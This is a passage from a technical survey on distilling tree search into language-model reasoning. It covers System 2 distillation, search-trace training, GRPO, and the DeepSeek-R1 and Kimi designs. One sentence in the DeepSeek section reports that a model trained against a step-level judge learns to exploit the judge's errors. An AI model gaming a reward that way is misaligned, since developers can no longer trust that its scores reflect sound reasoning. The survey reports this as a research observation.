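The methods described so far remove the search but keep the reasoning steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the steps too. In psychology, System 2 is slow, deliberate thought and System 1 is fast, automatic thought. The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with a prompting method that uses intermediate text, discarded that text, and trained the same model to give the final answer directly.

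They used no correct answers in training. Instead, they filtered the examples for consistency, for instance by sampling eight answers and keeping the majority answer. Besides chain-of-thought prompting, they tested three methods:

- Rephrase and Respond has the model restate the question before answering it.
- System 2 Attention has it rewrite the question without irrelevant or biased material.
- Branch-Solve-Merge has it judge two answers by listing criteria, applying each one separately and combining the scores. This comes closest to a tree, although it doesn't search for a solution.

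| Task and method | Direct answer | With the method | Direct answer after training | Tokens, method → trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words (Rephrase and Respond) | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Tracking coin flips (Rephrase and Respond) | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Questions with misleading hints (System 2 Attention) | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
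| Agreeing with human judges (Branch-Solve-Merge) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| GSM8K (chain of thought) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The trained model did better than the slower method on three of the first four tasks and matched or nearly matched it on the other. The judging task had the largest reduction in tokens, from more than 2,000 to four. On a second set of conversations that it hadn't trained on, the trained judge agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Branch-Solve-Merge.

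More than half of the improvement on the letter task, from 30% to 98%, came from practising the task on filtered answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, with the same consistency filter but no rephrasing, accuracy still rose to 69.5%. The same control produced no improvement on the coin flips, so the rephrasing did matter there.

Distillation failed on GSM8K, where the model scored 7%. The training answers were wrong 43% of the time, but that can't explain so low a score, because a model that had merely copied its teacher's accuracy would have scored above 50%. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B, with a tenth of the parameters, solved 47.9% of the same problems after training on paths with the steps left in, though the two experiments differ in other ways. In a word problem, later steps use numbers calculated in earlier ones, and a model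 that writes only the answer doesn't write those numbers down.

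## What happens when the whole search is written into the chain?

A developer can keep the search by training the model on the whole search trace, including dead ends. The model then also has to learn to choose which partial solution to extend next, because no outside program does this.

### Flattening a tree by hand

To flatten a tree, a program visits its nodes in some order and writes each one down. At a dead end it adds a phrase that marks the return, names the position it is returning to, and continues from there. Take 4, 5, 6 and 10 in the Game of 24, and suppose that a depth-first search opens with an unlucky addition:

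1. 4 + 5 = 9 (left: 6, 9, 10).
2. 6 + 9 = 15 (left: 10, 15).
3. 10 + 15 = 25. Not 24. Go back to 10, 15.
4. 15 − 10 = 5. Not 24. Go back to 6, 9, 10.
5. 10 − 6 = 4 (left: 4, 9).
6. 4 × 9 = 36. Not 24. Go back to 4, 9.
7. 4 + 9 = 13. Not 24. Go back to 4, 5, 6, 10.
8. 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 5, 6, 6).
9. 5 × 6 = 30 (left: 6, 30).
10. 30 − 6 = 24. Solved.

The trace has ten equations and four returns, and its last three lines are the clean solution. If the search had tried 10 − 4 first and 5 × 6 next, the trace and the solution would have been identical, so the length of a trace depends on the order in which the search visits nodes.

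A breadth-first search of the same tree would write both first steps, then the three second steps, then the five endings. Consecutive lines would often belong to different branches, so the trace would need labels to show which position each line continues. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, number the nodes for this purpose. Their traces also state the current numbers, the target, each choice of what to explore, each return and each check against the target. They leave out the scores that guided the original search and the reasons for pruning, so the model has to work those out internally.

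Real traces are much longer than the one above. In one of the paper's examples, the player must make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three operations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. The breadth-first trace for the same game contains more than 25 operations before it follows any one sequence to the end.

### The chain still pays for every node

Flattening the search removes some overhead, because it needs only one prompt and no pauses for an outside evaluator. But the model still generates every node it visits, and each new token takes more compute than the one before.

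The extra cost comes from attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the computation for a text of *T* tokens as:

*C* = *L* × (*aT* + *dT*(*T* + 1)/2)

Here *L* is the number of layers in the network, *a* is the work per token in each layer that doesn't depend on length, and *d* is the network's width. The second term is attention, which grows with the square of *T*. With the dimensions of their 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 43% more computation than sixteen separate attempts of 256 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same. As models get larger, *a* grows faster than *d*, so a trace must be longer before attention takes up most of the computation.

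The number of tokens can also grow much faster than the solution. In Countdown, the variant of the Game of 24 with a changing target, Qin and colleagues count 1,152 possible sequences of operations with four numbers and 46,080 with five. The solution grows only from three equations to four. Gandhi and colleagues kept to four numbers because traces for five could run to 60,000 tokens. At that length, attention would account for almost 90% of the computation in the 17-million-parameter model.

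Writing the whole search into the chain saves on prompts and waiting compared with an external search, but it reduces compute further only if the model learns to visit fewer nodes.

### Why show a model the failures?

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that ordinary training data leave out the work that a model most needs to learn. A textbook solution lists the successful steps in order but omits any failed attempts it took to find them. A model trained on textbooks therefore has to predict each line from the lines above it, even where a person could have found that line only by trying others first. The paper calls the full process behind a solution, including the exploration and the checking, a meta chain of thought (Meta-CoT).

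Leaving the search out of the chain does little harm on easy problems, where each step follows from the last. On hard problems, the model must either guess the right step or recognise it without searching, which training on selected paths tries to teach. This argument doesn't rule out that models can learn to recognise the right step, so that needs to be tested by experiment.

Gandhi and colleagues tested training on full search traces, using the numbers game Countdown. They generated 500,000 games with four numbers and tried to solve them with 12 simple search programs, all variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. They then trained a 250-million-parameter network from scratch on the traces, and an identical network on clean solutions to the same games. Only 57% of the traces reached the target, so the first network's training data contained 285,000 correct answers and the second's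 contained 500,000.

The network trained on traces solved 51.3% of new games, while the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%. The trace-trained network had no program to keep track of the game, so it had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per trace. It scored slightly below the average of the search programs it had copied.

Each network gets one output in the comparison, but a trace can run to 4,096 tokens, while a clean solution is a few lines long. The better network therefore used far more inference compute, which may explain part of its advantage.

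### Training for shorter traces

A model that has learned to imitate a search can generate many traces for the same problem, some shorter than others. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used this variation in *Beyond A\** to make the search more efficient.

Lehnert and colleagues started from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of positions it has discovered but not yet explored. It always explores the one with the lowest sum of the path length so far and the estimated distance remaining. The researchers logged each run as tokens, with one type of entry for adding a position to the list and another for exploring one. Each entry gives the position's coordinates and both distances. The solution follows the last entry. These sequences were 10 to 100 times longer than the solutions alone.

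The harder of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After training a small network on A* traces, they had it write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one if it ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original, fine-tuned the network on the result, and repeated the cycle twice more. They call the final model Searchformer. On 200 new puzzles, the share solved with the fewest possible moves was:

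| Training text | 45 million parameters | 175 million | 757 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 86.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| A* traces and solutions | 90.8% | 93.2% | – |
| Shortened traces, after three rounds | 93.7% | – | – |

On the puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*, the algorithm it started from. It also became more accurate as it learned to search more efficiently.

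If a trace is 10 to 100 times as long as the solution, cutting it by 26.8% still leaves it about 7 to 73 times as long. The largest network trained only on solutions came within the margin of error of Searchformer's accuracy. It has about 17 times as many parameters, so each token takes more compute, but it writes far fewer tokens because it leaves out the search. On these puzzles, a developer could apparently reach the same accuracy with either a larger network or a longer trace.

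Traces had a clearer advantage when training data were scarce or the problems were large. In a maze task, networks trained on traces did better than a larger network trained on solutions, even though they had a tenth as many examples. They also lost less accuracy as the mazes grew. Lehnert and colleagues warn, however, that the length of a trace may grow exponentially with the length of the best solution. Three rounds of shortening reduced the number of steps, but the experiment doesn't show that they slowed this growth.

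Gandhi and colleagues also trained their Countdown model further on its own successful traces. Three rounds added about 5 percentage points to its accuracy, and a reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces added about 6. The improved models visited fewer positions before finding an answer. They solved about 36% of a sample of training games on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 programs could solve.

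Training on a model's own successes requires the model to succeed first. To help it do so, Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, insert correct steps into failed searches. Suppose a model's trace for 4, 5, 6 and 10 tries several first steps but never 10 − 4. Their program picks one of the first steps the model explored, replaces it with 10 − 4, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model still fails from 5, 6 and 6, the program inserts 5 × 6 in the same way.

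Giving the model correct steps at the start would be simpler. When Moon and colleagues tried this, the model finished 73% of training games with one correct step and 92% with two. But the traces looked less and less like what the model would write itself, and fine-tuning on them could damage its ability to search. Inserting a correct step after some failed ones produces a more natural trace, but the failed steps use some of the 4,096 available tokens, leaving less room for the rest of the search.

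Fine-tuning on these traces raised accuracy by 13 points. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 75% on targets seen in training and 73% on new ones. Without the inserted steps, the same reinforcement learning reached about 65%. This is a large improvement within the same length limit, but the method can't help with problems that no person or program has solved, because it needs a known solution for every training problem.

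### Learning only when to turn back

A model may not need to see whole searches if it can learn to recognise a wrong step. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models on Countdown text. Some examples were clean solutions, and others started as clean solutions but then took a wrong step, followed by a special marker that means "go back". They left the wrong step out of the loss so that the models learned to write the marker after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

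When the trained model runs, a program samples several continuations. It keeps those without the marker, moves some of the others back one step, and lets the model try again. It then returns the candidate that the model gives the highest probability per token.

| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | Countdown games solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on clean solutions, one attempt | 28.6% |
| Trained with the marker, one attempt | 28.9% |
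| With the marker, 8 samples, no returns | 66.7% |
| With the marker, 32 samples, no returns | 70.7% |
| With the marker, 32 samples, one round of returns | 73.5% |

Nearly all of the gain of over 40% that Yang and colleagues attribute to self-backtracking comes from sampling attempts and discarding those that contain the marker. Going back and trying again adds about three points. In a single attempt, the model is no better than one trained on clean solutions. It has mainly learned to evaluate its own attempts, and an outside program still runs the search. A version with 3 billion parameters did worse, at 64.1%, and more rounds of backtracking hardly helped because the model's second attempts were too similar to one another.

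Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions that this search had found, distilling the successful paths as the methods in the previous section do. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about 40 points after one round and exceeded the search's accuracy after three. In this experiment, learning to turn back was most useful for finding good paths to train on.

### From puzzles to mathematics

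Competition mathematics lacks the small set of legal moves and the search programs available for Countdown and Sokoban, so a developer has to build the tree from the model's own attempts. In *ASTRO*, Joongwon Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo search over solutions to mathematics problems and rewrote the trees as prose, with sentences in which the writer doubts a step and returns to an earlier one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on these texts, then applied reinforcement learning. They report gains of 16 percentage points on Math500, about 27 on problems from the AMC (a US school competition) and 20 on the harder AIME.

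These are large improvements on problems stated in ordinary language, so the method works beyond games with a few legal moves. But the total gain comes from both the traces and reinforcement learning, which also improves models that were never trained on flattened trees.

Small models seem to benefit less from such texts. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models have difficulty learning from the long chains of large reasoning models and pick up the habit of overthinking, or continuing to reason when it serves no purpose. A model can copy phrases that express doubt or announce backtracking much more easily than it can judge when backtracking is worthwhile. If it learns only the phrases, it writes longer chains without searching any better. To address this, Yin and colleagues built new training chains with Monte Carlo search, balanced long and short ones, and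 adjusted the training losses to suit them.

### One long search or many short attempts

A fair test compares a written search with an alternative that uses the same amount of computation. Qin and colleagues made this comparison on two puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained one small network on depth-first traces and another on only the correct paths from those traces. The first network searched within one long chain, while the second wrote many independent attempts and a verifier picked out a correct one. They set the computation budgets using the formula given earlier.

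On Countdown, the network trained on correct paths won at every budget. On hard Sudoku boards, the network trained on traces won.

Gandhi and colleagues found that search traces doubled accuracy when each model produced one output. Qin and colleagues used similar traces on Countdown and found that the model without them did better once it could use the same amount of computation to make more attempts. So the doubling is good evidence that a model can use a longer output productively, but not that a written search is the most efficient use of those tokens.

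Depth probably explains much of the difference between the puzzles. A four-number Countdown game takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 empty cells. At 80% accuracy per step, a three-step attempt succeeds about half the time, so starting again takes little computation. Succeeding over 50 steps would take about 70,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, so returning to the last good position saves a great deal of work. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by joining two Countdown games into one longer game. The advantage of separate attempts shrank and in some cases reversed. When they shortened the Sudoku puzzles by filling in ten more cells, the advantage of traces shrank for the larger of two networks, but the result for the smaller one was unclear.

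The quality of the traces mattered too. Depth-first search had solved only 57% of the Countdown games, and the network closely copied its search patterns, including the wasteful ones. Making the network larger didn't help. The network trained on correct paths had no bad search to copy. It improved with size and solved most of its games within ten attempts. In Sudoku, the search that produced the traces solved about 97% of boards, so the network could still learn a lot from it.

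Qin and colleagues improved the network's results on Countdown by removing one intermediate step from the traces, so that the network had to look one move ahead without writing that move down. It then solved 124 of 200 test games instead of 102, about as many as the network trained on correct paths. The network was now doing some of the search internally, which uses no extra tokens.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a model that reasons in internal states instead of words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, it settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. The new answer was correct in 52% of these reversals, and the model was more accurate on these questions than on the rest. A model can evidently revise its answer without writing out the revision, though choosing among a few given options is much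 easier than searching a deep tree.

Qin and colleagues' comparison is limited in two ways that favour written search. First, separate attempts need a verifier. On Countdown, a majority vote did no better than a single attempt, partly because a game can have different correct solutions. Second, the trace network gained more from later reinforcement learning. At full length, it then solved nearly 70% of games, compared with 57% for the search it had copied. The other network became much better at its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further ones added little.

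### Keeping the branches apart

In a flattened trace, the model works on each new branch with all its earlier dead ends still in context, which takes computation and may distract it. Tree-structured language modeling (TSLM), a method from Kim and colleagues, keeps the tree but separates the branches. At each node, the model writes several possible next steps and marks each one as worth extending, a dead end, or the goal. A program then copies each promising branch into its own context, which contains the path to that node and any alternatives written earlier at each step along it, but nothing from unrelated branches.

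Kim and colleagues report that this method solved 100% of Game of 24 puzzles against 17% for a baseline. The 17% is the score of the same base model, Llama-3-8B, after fine-tuning on one correct chain per puzzle, when it makes a single attempt. It is not the score of a model trained on a flattened search. That model is in the middle column:

| Task | One correct chain | Whole search in one sequence | Separate branches |
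|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Finding a path, grids up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Finding a path, grids up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| Logic questions (ProntoQA) | 99.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

On the Game of 24, reinforcement learning reached 15%. Tree-of-thoughts search using the model trained on correct chains reached 32%, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the first 100 finished lines was correct.

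The whole-search column supports including failed attempts in the training chains. On the Game of 24 and the path-finding tasks, a model trained on complete searches did much better than one trained on correct chains, including on grids larger than any in its training data. On word problems, the flattened search added nothing. The 47% may understate how well flattening can work. The example trace for that baseline lists 48 operations for the first step, counting 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 separately, and Kim and colleagues had only 1,200 training puzzles. A more selective search would have produced a shorter trace that was probably easier to learn.

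The 100% is the accuracy of a whole breadth-first search, not a single chain, though Kim and colleagues count it as one attempt. The program tries up to five next steps from each node until it finds a solution. In a three-step game, that allows up to 125 finished lines, while the baseline writes one. The trained model is very good at proposing and marking steps. On 100 puzzles with no solution, its search correctly ended without an answer 97 times, whereas the other models nearly always invented one.

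Kim and colleagues found that search with separate branches ran faster on word problems than either the flattened trace or the external tree of thoughts. But training on complete trees multiplies the computation by roughly the average size of a tree, and at inference an outside program again manages the branches. The model still generates every node that the program explores.

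## Have today's reasoning models already absorbed the search?

Reasoning models search, to some degree, within one long chain of thought. Most of what their developers have published describes a training method that uses no trees. The developers had a model write many chains for each problem, checked the final answers, and trained the model to write more chains like the correct ones.

### How a model learns from final answers

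*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes one such method. For each question, a program samples a group of complete chains from the current model. It then checks each final answer, using a known result for mathematics and tests for programming. In the simplest version, a correct chain gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the right place in the output, but no reward depended on whether the steps were sound.

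The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each chain with the rest of its group. If chain *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative advantage less likely. For each chain, the algorithm maximises:

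min( ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ) − β*D*

Here ρᵢ is the chain's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability when the program sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so changing a chain's probability by much more than that in one update does not raise the objective. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, where *D* measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty.

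Suppose the program samples 16 chains and one is correct. That chain gets an advantage of 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct chain gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A correct chain therefore has a larger effect on the weights when correct chains are rare. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

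Writing 16 chains and checking their answers is already a crude search, and the training distils that search into a single chain. A model that solves a problem in 4% of its chains will find at least one solution in 48% of groups of 16. If training raises the success rate of a single chain to 48%, one chain is as likely to solve the problem as 16 were before.

This training assigns credit differently from copying a tree. Chain of Preference Optimization, for example, trains the model to avoid the steps that the search rejected. GRPO gives every part of a successful chain the same advantage, so if the model took a wrong turn and recovered, training reinforces both the wrong turn and the recovery. It also uses no evaluator of partial solutions, so the model can't pick up an evaluator's mistakes.

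The disadvantage is that the program finds only solutions the model can already write from start to finish. If the model solves a problem in one chain out of a thousand, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. On long problems, chains that never correct a mistake almost never succeed, so rewarding final answers favours chains that backtrack well, provided the samples include a few.

### Why DeepSeek and Kimi did without trees

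OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's report on the model, says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, the paper on meta chains of thought, argues that models need to learn this kind of behaviour. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 performs an "implicit search via chain of thought". That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's description is equally consistent with a model that discovered backtracking through trial and error and one that started from flattened search trees.

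DeepSeek published much more. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that had learned only to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to copy. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the final score as 77.9%. During training, the model's chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check earlier steps and try alternatives. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

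DeepSeek's researchers had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps, searched over those steps with a trained evaluator, trained both the model and the evaluator on the answers they found, and then repeated the process. This is close to the cycle in the LessWrong exchange, and they couldn't get it to scale. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so they limited how many each node could have, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train an evaluator good enough for the model to keep improving.

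They also had trouble scoring individual steps outside a tree. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is right. When another model judges the steps, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors. A rule that checks the final answer avoids these problems, but it works only for questions with a checkable answer.

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), researchers at Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reached a similar design by considering how tree search works. A search can be flattened into one sequence, so a model with a long enough context could carry it out as it writes, which they call implicit search. Like DeepSeek, they based rewards on final answers and used neither Monte Carlo search nor an evaluator.

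They also argued against using an evaluator during training. If one possible next step leads directly to the answer and another contains an error, an accurate evaluator would score the second step lower, and training would discourage it. But a model that takes the bad step, notices the error and still gets the answer has practised the error correction it needs for harder problems. Training that scores only the final answer would reward that practice.

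Both papers are good evidence that a developer can get large gains without an external tree. They are weaker evidence that trees are useless, and DeepSeek's researchers caution against drawing that conclusion from their failed attempts. Neither company eliminated the computation that search requires, since the model still writes out its search for every question. Guo and colleagues point out that R1, unlike Monte Carlo search and majority voting, uses less computation on easy problems by writing less, though they still saw it reason for too long on simple questions.

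### New abilities or better odds?

Training on final answers might enable a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model quicker to find solutions it could already write. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by sampling up to hundreds of chains per problem from open models before and after reinforcement learning. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

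The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the AIME, trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points at first but eventually fell behind.

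For example, suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of its chains and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 80% and lowers B to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the hardest grade-school problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 of these, and at least one chain was sound for 24. On the hardest AIME problems, the count was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. The pattern also held in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is almost impossible.

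They also measured how much of the base model's potential the training had captured. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 for all six algorithms they tried. As distillation, this was far from complete, because the base model could find many solutions by sampling that the trained model still didn't reliably produce in a single chain.

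The base model's advantage hardly matters to someone who wants an answer, because using it takes a hundred or more attempts and a verifier. It matters more to a developer who wants to repeat the cycle. The next round can teach only the solutions the model finds, and a model with fewer distinct approaches will find fewer solutions. Qin and colleagues saw the same narrowing in Countdown after reinforcement learning.

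Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Whether it does depends on how rarely a model can succeed at a problem and still count as able to solve it. Any text has some tiny probability, and they acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would include a correct solution. A model that goes from one success in 10,000 chains to one in two has learned nothing new by a strict standard, but it now needs 5,000 times fewer attempts on average. That reduction in search compute is most of what distillation is supposed to achieve.

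The amount of training matters too. One of the programming models in the study was trained for 832 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model for more than 10,000 in a separate experiment. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually make a model better than its base. Sampling 32 chains per question during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still did better when given enough attempts. *DeepSearch* reports that gains flatten out after thousands of steps, which is why it adds tree search to the training.

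*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, so reinforcement learning can be part of a process that widens what a model can solve. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so this is poor evidence that a model can get past its limit through reinforcement learning alone.

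Other results with teachers fit this. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek's own comparison at 32 billion parameters is just as clear:

| Same 32-billion-parameter base model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| After its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% |
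| After fine-tuning on R1's output | 72.6% | 83.3% |

Long chains of thought, including their checks and changes of approach, evidently transfer well through plain fine-tuning. But the teacher is a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the search in its chains. In the cycle proposed on LessWrong, the teacher would be the same model with search added, so any new ability would have to come from the search.

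### Systematic search or wandering

A model that writes "wait" and changes its approach isn't necessarily searching well. Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as exploring alternative solutions systematically. Strictly, systematic exploration would require the model to keep track of what it has tried, return to the right position after a dead end, and keep any branch that could still work. A model that wanders repeats some options and never tries others.

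Of these two faults, repetition wastes less computation. If one of *n* possible solutions is correct, trying them in order takes (*n* + 1)/2 attempts on average. Picking at random and forgetting every failure takes an average of *n* attempts, only about twice as many.

Skipping does more damage because its effect compounds with depth, as an evaluator's wrong rejections do. A model with a 90% chance of trying the right option at each level solves 73% of three-step problems but only 12% of twenty-step problems, so it could do well on a test of short problems and still fail most long ones.

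Better training could hide the fault for a long time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time at each level, its overall success rate falls to one half at about 7 levels. If it succeeds 99% of the time, that happens at about 69 levels. A developer would see the model handle longer problems as training improved, even though its success rate still fell exponentially with depth.

The Game of 24 allows a rough check because its whole search tree is small. Writing out every first, second and third step takes 4,572 lines (36 + 648 + 3,888), or about 69,000 tokens at 15 tokens per line, and would solve every game that has a solution. The reasoning models in *A Fragile Number Sense*, all from 2025, solved between 47% and 76% of their games, so they can't have been searching exhaustively and without errors.

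That doesn't mean they search badly. In most of their tests, Yue and colleagues let a model write up to 16,384 tokens, and a chain of that length would cover less than a quarter of this tree, so even in a game with three steps a model has to choose which branches to explore. When it fails, you can't tell from the score alone whether it chose badly, lost track of what it had tried or made an arithmetic mistake. A better test would vary only the depth of the problems and count the skipped and repeated branches in each chain.

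### How far can the chains shrink?

If much of a long chain is unnecessary, a developer can distil a second time, from a long chain into a short one. The Kimi researchers tried averaging the weights of a long-chain model and a short-chain model, and fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer from several sampled for each question. They also tried direct preference optimization, with the shortest correct answer preferred and longer ones rejected, and a further round of reinforcement learning that penalised length.

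*Kimi k1.5* reports that the short-chain model trained with reinforcement learning scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-chain model scored 77.5%. The short-chain model kept most of the accuracy and far outscored ordinary models of the time such as GPT-4o, which DeepSeek lists at 9.3%. But the 17-point loss is substantial, so the short chain hasn't fully replaced the long one.

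Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A\*-Thought*, use a search to decide which parts of a long chain to keep. They began with a public set of long chains and shortened each one as follows:

1. A program splits the chain into steps. GPT-2, a small and old model, scores each step by how closely it relates to both the question and the known solution.
2. The program starts a new chain from the highest-scoring step, together with the steps just before and after it.
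3. Once the new chain has at least five such pieces, a reasoning model tries to reach the solution from the question and those pieces alone. If it succeeds, the program stops and keeps the short chain.
4. Otherwise, the program takes the next two steps in order of score and adds the one with the lower cost. If it reaches 20 pieces without success, it keeps the original chain.

The cost has two parts, as in the A* algorithm. For a question *q*, a solution *s* and a shortened chain *t*, it is:

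*f* = −(β/|*t*|) log *P*(*t* | *q*) − (1/|*s*|) log *P*(*s* | *q*, *t*)

|*t*| and |*s*| are lengths in tokens, and *P* is the probability that the reasoning model assigns. The first part is low when the chain reads as plausible reasoning. The second is low when the chain makes the solution easy to predict, so it stands in for the distance that remains. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives the second part much more weight.

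They then fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on the shortened chains. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the full chains. They tested both on four sets of mathematics problems with a strict limit on the length of each answer. Dividing the average length by the average accuracy gives the tokens spent per correct answer:

| Token limit | Full chains: correct | Full chains: tokens per correct answer | Shortened chains: correct | Shortened chains: tokens per correct answer |
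|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 12.3% | 4,200 | 29.4% | 1,700 |
| 1,024 | 27.8% | 3,700 | 48.1% | 1,800 |
| 2,048 | 51.8% | 3,600 | 58.9% | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 70.6% | 4,000 | 69.3% | 2,700 |

The large differences at low limits mostly reflect which model manages to finish. At 512 tokens, nearly every answer from the model trained on full chains hit the limit. The last row is the better guide to how much of a chain is unnecessary. There, the model trained on shortened chains wrote 34% fewer tokens and lost about one point of accuracy. Xu and colleagues advertise a reduction of nearly 50%, but at this limit only the easiest problems come close to that:

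| At a limit of 4,096 tokens | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 46% | −2.1 points |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37% | −0.8 points |
| AMC (school competition) | 32% | none |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27% | −2.3 points |

Shortening the chains saves less as the problems get harder. The 4,096-token limit may explain part of this, since the full chains on olympiad problems averaged 3,500 tokens and many would probably have run past the limit. But we would also expect this trend if long chains are mostly padding on easy problems and contain more necessary search on hard ones. In that case, shortening saves the least on the problems where search uses the most tokens.

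Chains can also be shorter before any trimming, because a better model may choose the right path sooner. But it may also work through some steps internally without writing them down, so a short chain doesn't by itself prove that the model searched less. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models on mathematics, science and programming in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, and found that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the shortest and branched the least.

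## Can the cycle of search and distillation be repeated?

The cycle can be repeated in board games. Two groups developed it independently in 2017, and one of them used it to take a program from random moves to a level no human could match. Language models have since gone through a few rounds of it, with smaller and less reliable gains.

### Expert and apprentice

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their version Expert Iteration. The expert is a tree search, which is slow but strong. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move in a single pass, without looking ahead. One round goes as follows:

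1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. The developer trains a new apprentice to reproduce those preferences. This is the distillation step.
4. The new apprentice steers the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

Distillation can improve the apprentice only slightly if the search hardly outperforms it, and most of what the search found is lost if the new apprentice falls far short of the expert.

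Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9-by-9 Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first expert was a plain Monte Carlo search with 10,000 simulated games per move. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against the expert, so one pass through the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations.

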